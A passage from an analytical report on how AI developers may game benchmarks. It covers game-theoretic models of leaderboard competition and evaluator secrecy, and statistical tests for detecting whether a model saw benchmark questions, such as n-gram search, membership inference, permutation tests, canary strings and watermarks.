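Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with a wider range of work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard expected of a human colleague. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

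Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI had fitted its model more closely to the benchmarks. Hong and colleagues list training to the benchmark as one reason why scores and real work differ. But they also mention that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and a tie on the index can hide different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores for the previous versions of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra was behind by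 164 to 167. If Epoch's work depends more on the skills in which Claude is ahead, a gap could appear without any gaming. But different strengths can't fully explain the gap, because those two earlier models also tied on Epoch's tasks.

GDPx, another test of professional work, put the models in a different order. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis released it in November 2026, with 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but find it weak at software engineering. A model that did well only on familiar benchmarks would be unlikely to come first on a new one. This makes narrow coverage the more likely explanation for most of the 17 points, but it doesn't rule out gaming, since OpenAI could have trained its model on similar professional tasks. Re-testing both models on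 new questions of the same kinds as those in Epoch's index would help settle this. If they still tied, the gap at work would have to come from abilities that the index doesn't cover.

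## Models of competition between developers

Whether a developer benefits from gaming a benchmark depends partly on what its rivals do. A little training for the test may be enough to overtake rivals who do none, but if everyone trains for it, the same amount may only keep a developer in place. Game theorists study such situations by writing down each player's options and payoffs and working out which choices are stable. Several recent papers apply game theory, or the related theory of voting, to benchmarks. Their models are too simple to predict how much gaming occurs, but they help to show which conditions make it worthwhile.

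### A game about rank

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, describe a contest between developers whose models differ in latent capability, θ (theta). The developers know one another's capabilities, but the leaderboard's operator doesn't. Each developer chooses an amount of benchmark-specific effort, *e*, such as training on practice questions in the test's format. This effort raises the model's score, v(θ, e), but does nothing for its capability. The operator ranks the models by score, and each developer receives

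payoff = R(rank) − c(e)

R is the reward, such as publicity or customers, that a developer gets for its rank, and a lower rank never earns more than a higher one. The cost of effort is c(e), and each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.

The paper makes three assumptions about scores:

- With equal effort, a more capable model scores higher.
- Effort never lowers a score, but it has diminishing returns and the score approaches a limit.
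- The extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each developer, in which no developer can gain by changing only their own choice. It is pure if each developer chooses one amount of effort instead of picking at random between several.

In any pure equilibrium of this game, no developer spends anything on gaming. Such an equilibrium must rank the models by capability. If a weaker model ranked above a stronger one and its developer found the lead worth the spending, the stronger model's developer would find it worth taking, since it could do so without spending more. The least capable model is therefore last. Its developer gets the last-place reward whatever it spends, so it should spend nothing. The next model up can then beat it without any gaming, so its developer should spend nothing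 either. The same argument applies to each model in turn, up to the most capable.

This outcome is stable only if, for every model, the cost of just passing the one above is at least as large as the difference in reward. Only climbs of one place need to be checked, because under the paper's assumptions a longer climb costs at least as much as the one-place climbs that make it up. If any climb costs less than the reward it adds, no pure equilibrium exists.

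### An overtaking cost of 4, then 15

Suppose that developer A has a better model than developer B, and that first place is worth 10 more than second. Each unit of effort reduces a developer's payoff by 1, and B comes first only if it puts in more than 4 units of effort beyond what A does.

If neither spends anything, B can gain about 6 by spending 4 and taking the lead. A can regain the lead with a little effort of its own, B can add a little more, and so on. Once A has spent 6, B would have to spend 10 to pass it, which is all that first place is worth, so B spends nothing. But then A is wasting its 6, because it would lead anyway. If A stops spending, B can again overtake it by spending 4, so no pair of efforts is stable.

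If overtaking costs 15 instead, B would lose 5 by doing it. Neither developer spends anything, and the better model comes first.

The paper's abstract says that current benchmarks create games with no Nash equilibrium, but the theorem rules out only pure-strategy equilibria. With an overtaking cost of 4, the example has an equilibrium in which both developers choose their spending at random. Each spends nothing 40% of the time. Otherwise A spends between 0 and 6 and B between 4 and 10, with every amount in the range equally likely. B's model, the weaker one, comes first 42% of the time, and the developers spend an average of 6 in total competing for a prize worth 10.

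The paper also does not measure the value of a rank on any real leaderboard, so the claim about current benchmarks is a conjecture. It is most plausible where scores are close together, as on old benchmarks where every leading model does well and very hard new ones where every model does badly. How rewards fall with rank also matters. If only first place is rewarded, the pressure is greatest between the top two. If the top ten all receive the same reward, it is greatest around tenth place.

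### Tune-before-test as a deterrent

Tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same fine-tuning before scoring it, can correct for practice models have already had on the benchmark task. Chen, Zhang and Hardt ask whether it would also discourage developers from giving their models more practice. If the shared fine-tuning gives every model the easy gains, a developer has to do much more training to move up a place in the ranking.

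They tested this on Winogrande, a benchmark that asks which noun a pronoun refers to. They fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each, and fitted a curve to each model's scores. They used the curves to calculate the fewest extra training steps any model would need to pass the next one up. This minimum was 18 steps with no shared preparation and 384,668 steps, or about 3 million examples, after 3,000 shared steps.

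The second figure is an extrapolation. The researchers trained no model for more than 3,000 steps, so it relies on the curves holding for about 128 times as long. It also comes from a single model family. The researchers used size as a stand-in for capability and assumed that all five models had had about the same practice beforehand. Each model is at least twice as large as the next one down, while neighbours on a real leaderboard can be almost equally capable and much easier to pass. On HellaSwag, another of the nine benchmarks, the smaller models couldn't catch the larger ones at all, which the researchers attribute to the large differences in size. They say that their assumptions largely hold on the nine benchmarks, with a few anomalies.

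They also estimate that if moving up a place were worth 1,000 steps of training, about 4 steps of shared preparation, or 32 examples, would be enough to stop the keenest challenger. So little training could deter future gaming, but it would not cancel out practice that models have already had. To do that, the 56-model study used about 100,000 questions for MMLU alone.

The theory also needs a stronger assumption than the paper states. Suppose that

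score = (θ + e) / (1 + θ + e)

which satisfies all three assumptions. If A has θ = 9 and B has θ = 5, they score 90% and 83.3% without any effort, and B needs just over 4 units to pass A. After 90 units of shared preparation they score 99% and 98.96%, and B still needs just over 4. No amount of shared preparation changes this. The paper's proof that models keep different scores in the limit overlooks the possibility that the gap between them shrinks towards zero. Tune-before-test does deter gaming if weaker models level off at lower scores, as the Qwen2.5 models seemed to. It may deter nobody on a benchmark where any model can get close to 100% with enough practice.

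### How many datasets a developer must train on

An operator can also make overtaking harder by changing how it combines results. Many benchmarks consist of separate datasets, such as the 57 subjects in MMLU, and a developer may not need to train on all of them to come first. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) treats each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate. Training on a dataset's test questions is then like bribing a voter to rank one candidate first.

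If the leaderboard uses average scores, the developer should start by training on the datasets where its model has the most room to improve. A model that trails the MMLU leader by an average of 5 points over the 57 subjects has to make up 57 × 5 = 285 points in total. If it could gain 30 points on each subject it trained on, it would need to train on 10 subjects.

The researchers calculated this for every model on two public leaderboards, using four ranking rules. The table shows how many datasets the median model would need.

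| Ranking rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Under pairwise majority, the winner must do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the datasets. A model's mean win rate is the share of models it equals or beats on a dataset, averaged across all datasets. Mean win rate is the hardest rule to manipulate because a huge gain on one dataset counts only for the number of models overtaken there. With average scores, the same gain can make up for small deficits on many other datasets.

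Models near the top are more likely to cheat than the median model, which is a long way from first place. On MMLU, two of the 22 models could overtake the leader by training on five subjects or fewer when the ranking used average scores, but none could when it used mean win rate.

Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard software solved both real cases exactly.

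The model's assumptions mostly favour a developer that cheats. In the model, training raises the score on a chosen dataset to 100% and does no harm elsewhere, and rivals don't respond. If training raised scores by less, the developer would need to train on more datasets. It might need fewer if training on one subject also helped with others, which isn't included in the model.

One weakness of mean win rate is that a model's position depends on which other models are on the list. The same dependence lets developers gain by adding near-copies to a leaderboard based on votes. HELM, the evaluation project behind the MMLU results, originally used mean win rate but chose average scores for a new ranking in 2025, partly because of this dependence.

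In the game about rank, the number of datasets a developer must train on to overtake its rivals can serve as the cost of overtaking them. Suppose that first place on MMLU were worth as much as it costs to train on 20 subjects. The median model's developer would then profit from gaming a ranking by average score, because reaching first place would require training on only 16 subjects. It would not profit from gaming a ranking by mean win rate, which would require 44 or 45.

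### Tests that developers can't see in advance

The analysis so far has assumed that the benchmark covers everything that matters. In practice, an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that people need a model for, and developers may know of others. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, study a game between one evaluator and one developer under these conditions. Society's benefit is the model's average performance on the full set of tasks, F, weighted by each task's importance. In this game, training for a tested task makes the model better at it, and the harm comes from neglecting the other tasks.

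With a fixed public test, a developer's score depends only on the published tasks, so the developer has no reason to work on any others. The researchers prove that, whichever tasks the evaluator publishes, a missing task could be important enough to make the developer's best choice bad for society. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, and the loss may be small if skills learned for the published tasks carry over to the rest.

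A private test can give the developer a reason to improve performance on tasks that the evaluator cannot test. Suppose the evaluator keeps its list of tasks secret and scores the finished model on one chosen at random. The developer's best strategy is to maximise average performance, weighting each task by how likely it seems to appear. For example, the evaluator might be able to test only mathematics and coding, while the developer knows that users also need translation. The developer would ignore translation if the list were public, but if the list is secret and the developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a translation task, it gives translation a quarter of the weight.

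Keeping a benchmark's contents secret helps when developers overestimate what the evaluator can test. A developer that correctly guesses that only mathematics and coding are tested will neglect translation, just as it would if the test were public.

One random task gives a very noisy score. Averaging *k* tasks reduces the variance to about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of scores between tasks, but it also reveals more of the list. After *t* rounds the developer has seen kt tasks and can start to specialise in what the evaluator tends to test. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts out with an accurate view of which tasks matter, and prove that

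loss to society ≤ 4B · kt / (kt + |F|)

Here |F| is the number of tasks that matter, and B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task. The loss is a weighted average of such differences, so it can never exceed B. The bound is greater than B when

4kt > kt + |F|, or kt > |F| / 3

With 400 tasks and 32 revealed per round, the bound becomes uninformative in the fifth round, when the developer has seen 160 tasks and the bound is 1.14B. The paper states that the loss itself approaches 4B over time, which is impossible. A tighter version of the same proof replaces 4B with 2B, so the bound stays informative until kt reaches |F|.

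The evidence that the loss actually grows comes from a simulation, since an upper limit alone can't show this. The researchers reduced the results of 48 models on MMLU-Pro to eight underlying skills, then created a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of these tasks, which involved only four of the skills. The loss increased from round to round, and faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks each time, but it was no more than a few thousandths on a scale where task scores run from 0 to 1.

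The proposed remedy is to keep changing what the test covers. In the model, the evaluator discovers gaps in coverage, for example through users' complaints, and in each round devotes a share ρ of the test to filling one. When the simulation included these corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. A rolling benchmark that adds new questions but always covers the same subjects doesn't have this effect. It makes memorised answers useless, but developers can still ignore every other subject.

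Truong and colleagues also give a rule of thumb for the best number of tasks per round:

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

If σ = 0.3, ρ = 0.1 and |F| = 400, the rule gives about two tasks. An average over two tasks has a standard error of about 21 points, which is far too noisy for most leaderboards, although comparisons are less noisy when all models face the same tasks. The rule is only a rough guide because it adds the variance to a bound on the loss. It does show that secrecy has a serious drawback if it means revealing very few tasks. The researchers also acknowledge that outsiders can't easily audit a private test.

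### Which contestants game

In the game about rank, effort can only inflate the score, but real developers can also try to build a better model. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) includes both options in a model of machine-learning contests. Creative effort, such as designing a new method, is more productive for contestants with more expertise, while mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings, is equally productive for everyone. Both kinds of effort raise the score, but the organiser wants only the creative kind.

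The paper compares each contestant with someone who has no rivals or prizes but still benefits from a good result. A contestant counts as gaming if they do more mechanistic work than that person and no more creative work. The paper's first version, *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, called this "benchmark hacking".

Only contestants below some level of ability game the benchmark. Everyone tries harder in a contest, and mechanistic effort, such as tuning, has diminishing returns. Able contestants therefore soon reach the point where creative work adds more to the score. For the least able, creative work adds so little that more tuning remains the better choice. The proof allows the threshold to lie below the weakest contestant, in which case nobody games the benchmark.

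The result depends on the definition of gaming. The contest can lead able contestants to do more tuning too, but they do not count as gaming it because they also do more creative work. If gaming means any effort that raises the score without helping the organiser, able contestants game too.

For evidence, Qiu and colleagues used about 1,500 public scripts by entrants in 28 Kaggle contests held between 2010 and 2021. A language model counted the creative and mechanistic techniques in each script. Extracting titles such as "Doctor" from passengers' names to estimate their age and status counted as creative, and taking a variable's logarithm counted as mechanistic. Entrants whom Kaggle rates as experts used more creative techniques than other entrants (about twice as many according to one passage of the paper, and about 50% more according to another) but about as many mechanistic ones.

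This supports the distinction between the two kinds of effort better than it supports the claim about gaming. Everyone in the data was working in a contest, so the data can't show how a contest changes behaviour. Only about 3% of entries came with public code. Kaggle also bases the expert rating on how many people upvote an entrant's shared notebooks, and readers may well upvote creative ones. If so, the rating partly measures the creativity it is supposed to predict.

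The model also predicts that once AI makes mechanistic work productive enough, everyone will rely on that work, experts and novices will get the same results, and scores will stop being informative. The Kaggle contests took place before ChatGPT's release, so they can't be used to test this prediction.

### Whether developers converge

Competition might also make models more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) represents developers as dividing real investment between abilities such as coding and creative writing. Each developer tries to maximise its chance of winning comparisons with rivals, minus its costs. Developers that are good at improving the same abilities can end up with similar models, while lasting differences in developers' strengths can keep their models distinct.

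This game can have a pure equilibrium, because a slightly better model wins slightly more comparisons whether or not its rank changes. The equilibrium can disappear if a tiny lead wins nearly every comparison. In the paper's example, two developers pay α for each unit of investment, and the chance of winning follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the lead multiplied by a constant τ. When the two are level, a small extra investment raises the chance of winning at a rate of τ/4. If τ/4 is more than α, each developer wants to pull ahead. Once one does, the other either overtakes it or gives up, much as A and B did above.

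To see what happens in practice, the researchers studied Arena ratings for 422 models in eight categories from March 2024 to September 2026. Performance levels converged. From July 2024, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the 50th fell by 66%. Part of this narrowing could be due to the list growing longer, since the 50th-best of 400 models is likely to be closer to the top than the 50th-best of 100.

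Developers also improved more where they were further behind. Among 12 developers, an extra 10 points of deficit in a category was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement at the next release. Raman and colleagues corrected for noise in the votes, which hardly changed the estimate. But a release can also be unusually weak in one category for reasons unrelated to voting, and the next one would then tend to look better even without competition.

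The models kept distinct strengths and weaknesses rather than becoming interchangeable. Given each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, 29 of 104 developer-category pairs did better than expected in every quarter or worse than expected in every quarter. For instance, Cohere was consistently strong in creative writing and Anthropic was consistently weak in English. These differences grew and then shrank. Over roughly the same period, usage spread across more companies on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models.

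The researchers don't claim that leaderboards caused these changes, and ratings can't show whether the models became more useful or only better at pleasing voters. But in the game where developers compete for rank, they have more incentive to game the leaderboard when the top ratings are close together, because they need fewer points to gain a place.

### Where the models disagree

The models differ on whether competition can reach a stable outcome, mainly because they assume different things about how much a developer gains from a small lead. On Arena, the first-ranked AI model beats others near the top only slightly more often than it loses to them. The smooth model of Raman and colleagues is the better description if customers respond in proportion to such small differences, while the game about rank fits better if they mostly choose whichever AI model is first. Researchers could help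 to decide between them by looking for cases in which two AI models swapped places while their ratings hardly moved, and checking whether usage jumped.

The two models also seem to conflict on prizes. In the game about rank, steeper prizes, meaning larger differences in reward between ranks, make it harder to keep gaming at zero. Qiu and colleagues find that steeper prizes reduce the number of contestants who game, and recommend them. But in their model steeper prizes also lead everyone to aim for a higher score, so contestants who still only game must do more of it. Comparing scripts from similar contests with different prizes would show whether the fall in the number of gamers outweighs the extra gaming by those who remain, though it would probably take more than 28 contests.

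Qiu and colleagues predict that the weakest contestants will game a benchmark, whereas the game about rank predicts gaming by any developer just below a valuable place and by the rival defending it. The evidence so far is mixed. Several lesser-known models lost far more points on GSM1k than the leading ones did, which fits the first prediction. Meta's specially adapted Llama 4 entry on LMArena fits the second. A better test would run many models on new questions and check whether the excess in their old scores depends more on general ability or on how close they were to the next place.

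Tune-before-test reduces the advantage of practising for the tasks on the test but gives developers no reason to work on anything else. Private tests can broaden what developers work on, but they don't make overtaking a close rival any less valuable. An operator could measure the effect of secrecy by announcing a randomly chosen half of a new benchmark's task types. If the next models improved more on the announced half, the difference would show how much developers target what they know will be on the test. Scoring both halves again after equal fine-tuning would show how much of that difference came from practice.

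## Tests for whether a model has seen the benchmark

Developers have less reason to train on a benchmark's questions if outsiders can find out. The tests outsiders can run depend on their access. A few developers publish their training data. Others release the model, which lets anyone calculate the probability it assigns to each token of a text. With most commercial models, outsiders see only the answers.

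Most of the methods are statistical tests of a null hypothesis, usually that the model has not seen the benchmark. They calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A test that flags a model when p is below 0.05 should wrongly flag about 5% of models that have not seen the benchmark, but only if the test's other assumptions are correct, and on real benchmarks they often aren't.

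### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test questions. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes one method, which looks for runs of 13 words that appear in both. The method has no formal null hypothesis, but its reasoning is similar to that of a significance test, because two unrelated texts are very unlikely to share a long run of words.

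Searching a model's training data for passages from a benchmark can show whether the model has seen it, but the result depends heavily on the length of the passage. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched the training data of the open model OLMo 2 for passages from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A 15-word passage from the middle of the problem turned up for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. A 25-word passage, which is much less likely to match by chance, turned up for 77 of 219. Very short matches are almost no evidence that the model has seen a problem, since the phrase "Express your answer as a common fraction" appears 6,519 times in that data.

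Even a long match between a benchmark and a model's training data does not prove that the data included the test questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reading test SQuAD uses passages from Wikipedia, so training data that includes Wikipedia will match SQuAD even if it contains none of the questions.

The main weakness of text search is that it misses paraphrases. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, cite earlier work in which training on reworded questions raised scores on the originals. *TRACER* (2026) describes checks that are harder to evade by rewording because a language model compares the meaning of two texts. But someone then has to decide how similar two exercises must be before one counts as a leak of the other. *Soft contamination*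 argues that material close to the test is now so common in training data that recent benchmark gains reflect both real improvement and exposure to that material.

Outsiders can't search data that a developer keeps private. *DyePack* (2025) notes that they also can't check a developer's statement that it removed test questions.

### Using token probabilities

Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they were trained on, and membership inference tests use this to infer whether a text was in the training data. The simplest, called Loss, averages the log-probabilities of the text's tokens and flags the text if the average is high. Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, because unseen text usually contains a few surprising words. A third, zlib, also adjusts for how far a standard program can compress the text, so that repetitive text isn't flagged merely because it is easy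 to predict.

Tests that use the probability a model assigns to a text start from the null hypothesis that the model was not trained on it. The threshold for rejecting that hypothesis has to be set using texts that were certainly not in the training data. These tests fail mainly because some text is predictable anyway. A model can assign a higher probability to a routine question it was never trained on than to an unusual one it was trained on once.

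Oren and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a benchmark with itself. Public benchmarks list their questions in a particular order, and a model that learned from the published file may have picked up that order too. The auditor joins the questions into one long text, calculates its probability, then shuffles the questions and repeats the calculation many times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random orders at least as probable as the published one) / (1 + number of random orders)

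Suppose the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to each of 99 random orders. Then p = (1 + 0) / (1 + 99) = 1/100. If the model had never seen the benchmark, and the published order were itself random, each of the 100 orders would be equally likely to be the most probable, so the published order would have a 1 in 100 chance.

This test works only if the order of the questions carries no information. If a benchmark lists all its chemistry questions and then all its history questions, each chemistry question makes the next one easier to predict. A model that has never seen the benchmark will then assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, and the test will flag it. Numbered questions, or questions that get steadily harder, cause the same problem. Oren and colleagues therefore advise benchmark makers to shuffle their questions before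 publication and state that they did. For existing benchmarks, they ran the test on models that could not have seen the questions, such as GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. They left out the 14 of MMLU's 57 files on which the test flagged one of these models.

Getting a very small p-value would require an enormous number of random orders. A faster version of the test splits the questions into about 50 blocks and shuffles only within each block. It uses a t-test to check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to the shuffled orders on average.

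The test's sensitivity was measured on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia text and ten small test sets. The test missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data and caught all seven that appeared 10 times or more, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In a further experiment, it began to detect sets at about four copies. The test would fail if a developer shuffled or reworded the questions before training.

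The test found little sign of exposure in four public models. The most suspicious result was p = 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Across about 30 combinations of model and benchmark, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck is roughly 3%, so the researchers treat the result as borderline.

Dataset inference compares the benchmark with similar questions that the model has not seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes a version called LLM Dataset Inference. It calculates several membership scores for every question in both sets, each indicating whether the model was trained on that question, and uses part of the data to learn how best to combine them. A t-test on the remaining data then checks whether the combined scores give stronger evidence of training for the benchmark questions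 than for the others. The null hypothesis is that any difference between the sets is due to chance, so the test is valid only if both sets come from the same distribution.

Even the training and test questions of a single benchmark may not meet that condition. LLM Dataset Inference flagged three sizes of OLMo 2 as having seen the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test. The models had seen neither set, so the method was probably detecting differences in style or difficulty. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to solve this problem by having a language model write the comparison texts. When that model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, its texts were easy to tell from real ones, and the difference hid any sign of exposure.

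CoDeC instead compares the probability a model gives a question with and without another item from the same benchmark placed before it. The added item usually helps on an unfamiliar benchmark by showing the style, but on a familiar one it adds little and can even interfere with recall of memorised text. The score is the share of questions that become less probable. A score above 80% counts as strong evidence of exposure, though the method gives no p-value. Its main weakness is that text that merely resembles the training data also raises the score.

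### Using answers alone

When only a model's answers are available, the most common method is to give the model the first part of a question and see whether it writes the rest. The null hypothesis is that the model has not seen the question. The method assumes that nobody could guess the ending, an assumption Anand tested on seven open models.

The questions came from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The models never completed a question exactly after seeing the first 60% of it, but they did so in 8.6% of cases after seeing 80%. Three of the models may have been trained on the 2025 questions, but the rate was still 6.2% on the 2026 questions, which are newer than every model. AIME questions often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the first 80%. Accepting near matches produced more false alarms, 13.1% at 80% and 2.1% at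 60%.

Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of a question, leaving at least 15 words to complete and requiring an exact match. Checking whether unrelated models can finish the same question also helps. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, this check cut the share of near matches from 22.6% to 11.4%. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, at most 1.6% remained.

The completion test may also miss exposure. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. DeepSeek's further-trained version of the model did so in 2.6%. The further training may have erased the memory, or it may only have stopped the model from reciting the problems, leaving the benefit of exposure intact. Anand says the result is consistent with the test missing exposure but doesn't prove that it did.

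In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea behind CoDeC so that it needs no probabilities. They ask the model to predict the next token at positions in a text, with and without related passages in front, and count how many predictions the passages correct and how many they spoil. In one patent from a small model's training data, the passages corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. In a patent from 2025, which the model had not seen, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1. Checking 16 well-chosen positions in each text worked almost as well as checking many more.

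An auditor can also compare a model's scores on the benchmark with its scores on reworded or matched questions. The null hypothesis is that the model does no better on the originals than its general ability would predict. Differences in difficulty between the old and new questions confound this comparison. The test can also miss exposure, because a model trained on reworded questions may do equally well on the originals and the auditor's rewordings. ConStat, a statistical version of the test, adjusts for how other models perform, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that it still needs a defensible reference benchmark.

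### Marks planted in advance

A new benchmark can include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that a model could only learn from the benchmark itself. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes one in every task. Model developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it, and auditors can test whether a model has learned it. If the model assigns the canary a higher probability than it assigns to each of 99 other random strings of the same form, the p-value for the hypothesis that it never saw the canary is 1/100.

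Canary strings work only if they stay with the questions. Someone who copies a question into a forum post will probably leave the string out, and a developer can delete it. A model could also learn the string from a page that discusses canaries but contains no questions. Most software that removes duplicates from training data doesn't look for canaries, according to *The benchmark leak* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co.

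A watermark runs through the wording of the questions, so it's harder to remove. Sander and colleagues had a language model reword each question before release. At every step, a secret key and the two preceding tokens divided the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the rewording model favoured green tokens. To test a suspect model, an auditor feeds it the published questions, records its most probable next token at each position and counts how many are green. If the watermark has not influenced the model, the expected share is half. In one experiment, a model exposed to 16 copies of the questions chose green tokens 53% of the time over about 47,000 positions. The standard error is 0.5/√47,000, or 0.23 percentage points, so the 3-point excess is about 13 standard errors.

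The researchers then trained models with a billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, adding different numbers of copies of three watermarked benchmarks:

| Copies | ARC-Easy: gain and p-value | ARC-Challenge: gain and p-value | 5,000 MMLU questions: gain and p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.3 points, 0.001 | 3.1 points, 0.06 | 5.1 points, 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 9.5 points, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 points, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.2 points, below 10⁻¹² |
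| 16 | 18.2 points, below 10⁻¹² | 24.9 points, below 10⁻¹² | 23.5 points, below 10⁻¹² |

The watermark therefore revealed most exposure that was large enough to matter. But the auditor needs the model's next-token predictions, and the test loses statistical power if the model divides text into different tokens from the model that reworded the questions. Rewording can also spoil a question, especially in mathematics. Sander and colleagues designed the method for accidental exposure, and a developer could weaken the watermark by deliberately rewording the questions again.

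Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, mark a benchmark in a way that auditors can detect from a model's answers alone. They secretly choose 250 pairs of ordinary words at random and edit the questions so that the words in each pair appear together more often. Later they ask the suspect model to write 20,000 quiz questions and check whether the chosen pairs appear together more often than other pairs. The null hypothesis is that the model's output doesn't depend on which pairs were chosen. Because the choice was random, the test's false alarm rate is guaranteed for any model.

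### What a positive result means

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the model has not been trained on the benchmark, so it can't by itself give the probability that this assumption is true, which also depends on how common such training is. Sander and colleagues are therefore mistaken to call the p-value an upper bound on that probability.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models were exposed to a benchmark. A test catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

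- exposed and flagged: 0.60 × 100 = 60
- unexposed but flagged: 0.05 × 900 = 45

Of the 105 flagged models, 60 (57%) were exposed, so 43% of accusations would be wrong even though the test's false alarm rate is only 5%. If half of all models had been exposed, 92% of the flagged models would have been exposed. A second test with the same error rates would raise the original 57% to 94% for models that failed both, but only if the two tests' errors were independent, which is unlikely if both rely on token probabilities.

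### Error rates in recent comparisons

Lau and colleagues compared their method with four others on 11 open models whose training data is known. They set each method's threshold so that the method flagged about 5% of unseen datasets. The last column applies the calculation above to their results, assuming that 10% of datasets were exposed.

| Method | Access needed | Exposed datasets caught | Share of flagged datasets that were exposed |
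|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Token probabilities | 12.0% | 21% |
| Min-K% | Token probabilities | 13.4% | 23% |
| zlib | Token probabilities | 14.7% | 25% |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | 69.8% | 61% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | Answers alone | 89.3% | 66% |

The first three methods are close to useless here, since flagging datasets at random would catch 5%. The good results for the last two need more caution because all the unseen datasets date from after the models' training, so they may also differ from the training data in topic and style. The researchers reply that such differences would hardly explain why related passages make predictions worse on seen text.

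Zarzecki and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, ran a harder test on four sizes of the Pythia model, using seen and unseen texts from the same four sources. CoDeC flagged all 32 combinations as seen, half of them wrongly. It gave seen and unseen texts almost the same score, so a different threshold would not have helped. CoDeC seems able to detect whether a model was trained on similar text, but not whether it was trained on a particular test.

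Their full comparison covered 25 models, including ones for medicine and for Polish. Adding up the results by method gives:

| Method | Correct results | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC, counting "uncertain" as not correct | 71 of 144 | 49% |

Overall, 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. Some tasks contained few exposed datasets, so always answering "not exposed" would give a high share of correct results. On OLMo 2, that answer would have been right 15 times out of 18, while LLM Dataset Inference was right 12 times and CoDeC 9 times. The researchers used default settings throughout, and careful tuning might improve the results.

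Comparisons of watermarks come mostly from people who have designed one. In 60 fine-tuning runs, Huang and colleagues detected their own watermark 58 times. A rival method called TRACE succeeded 36 times, and a version of Sander and colleagues' watermark that uses only answers succeeded 10 times. Huang and colleagues also found that STAMP, which compares the probability of published questions with that of privately held rewordings, can give false alarms more often than its stated rate. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) had reported that STAMP detected four copies of a benchmark when Sander and colleagues' watermark, at moderate strength, did not. Each team's method does best in its own experiments, so their ranking is uncertain.

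### How later training changes the effect

Most developers pre-train a model on a huge collection of text, then use fine-tuning on worked examples, reinforcement learning or both. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) followed the effect of leaked test questions through these stages. They pre-trained two versions of each of four small models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families on another 25 billion tokens. For one version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of Python exercises.

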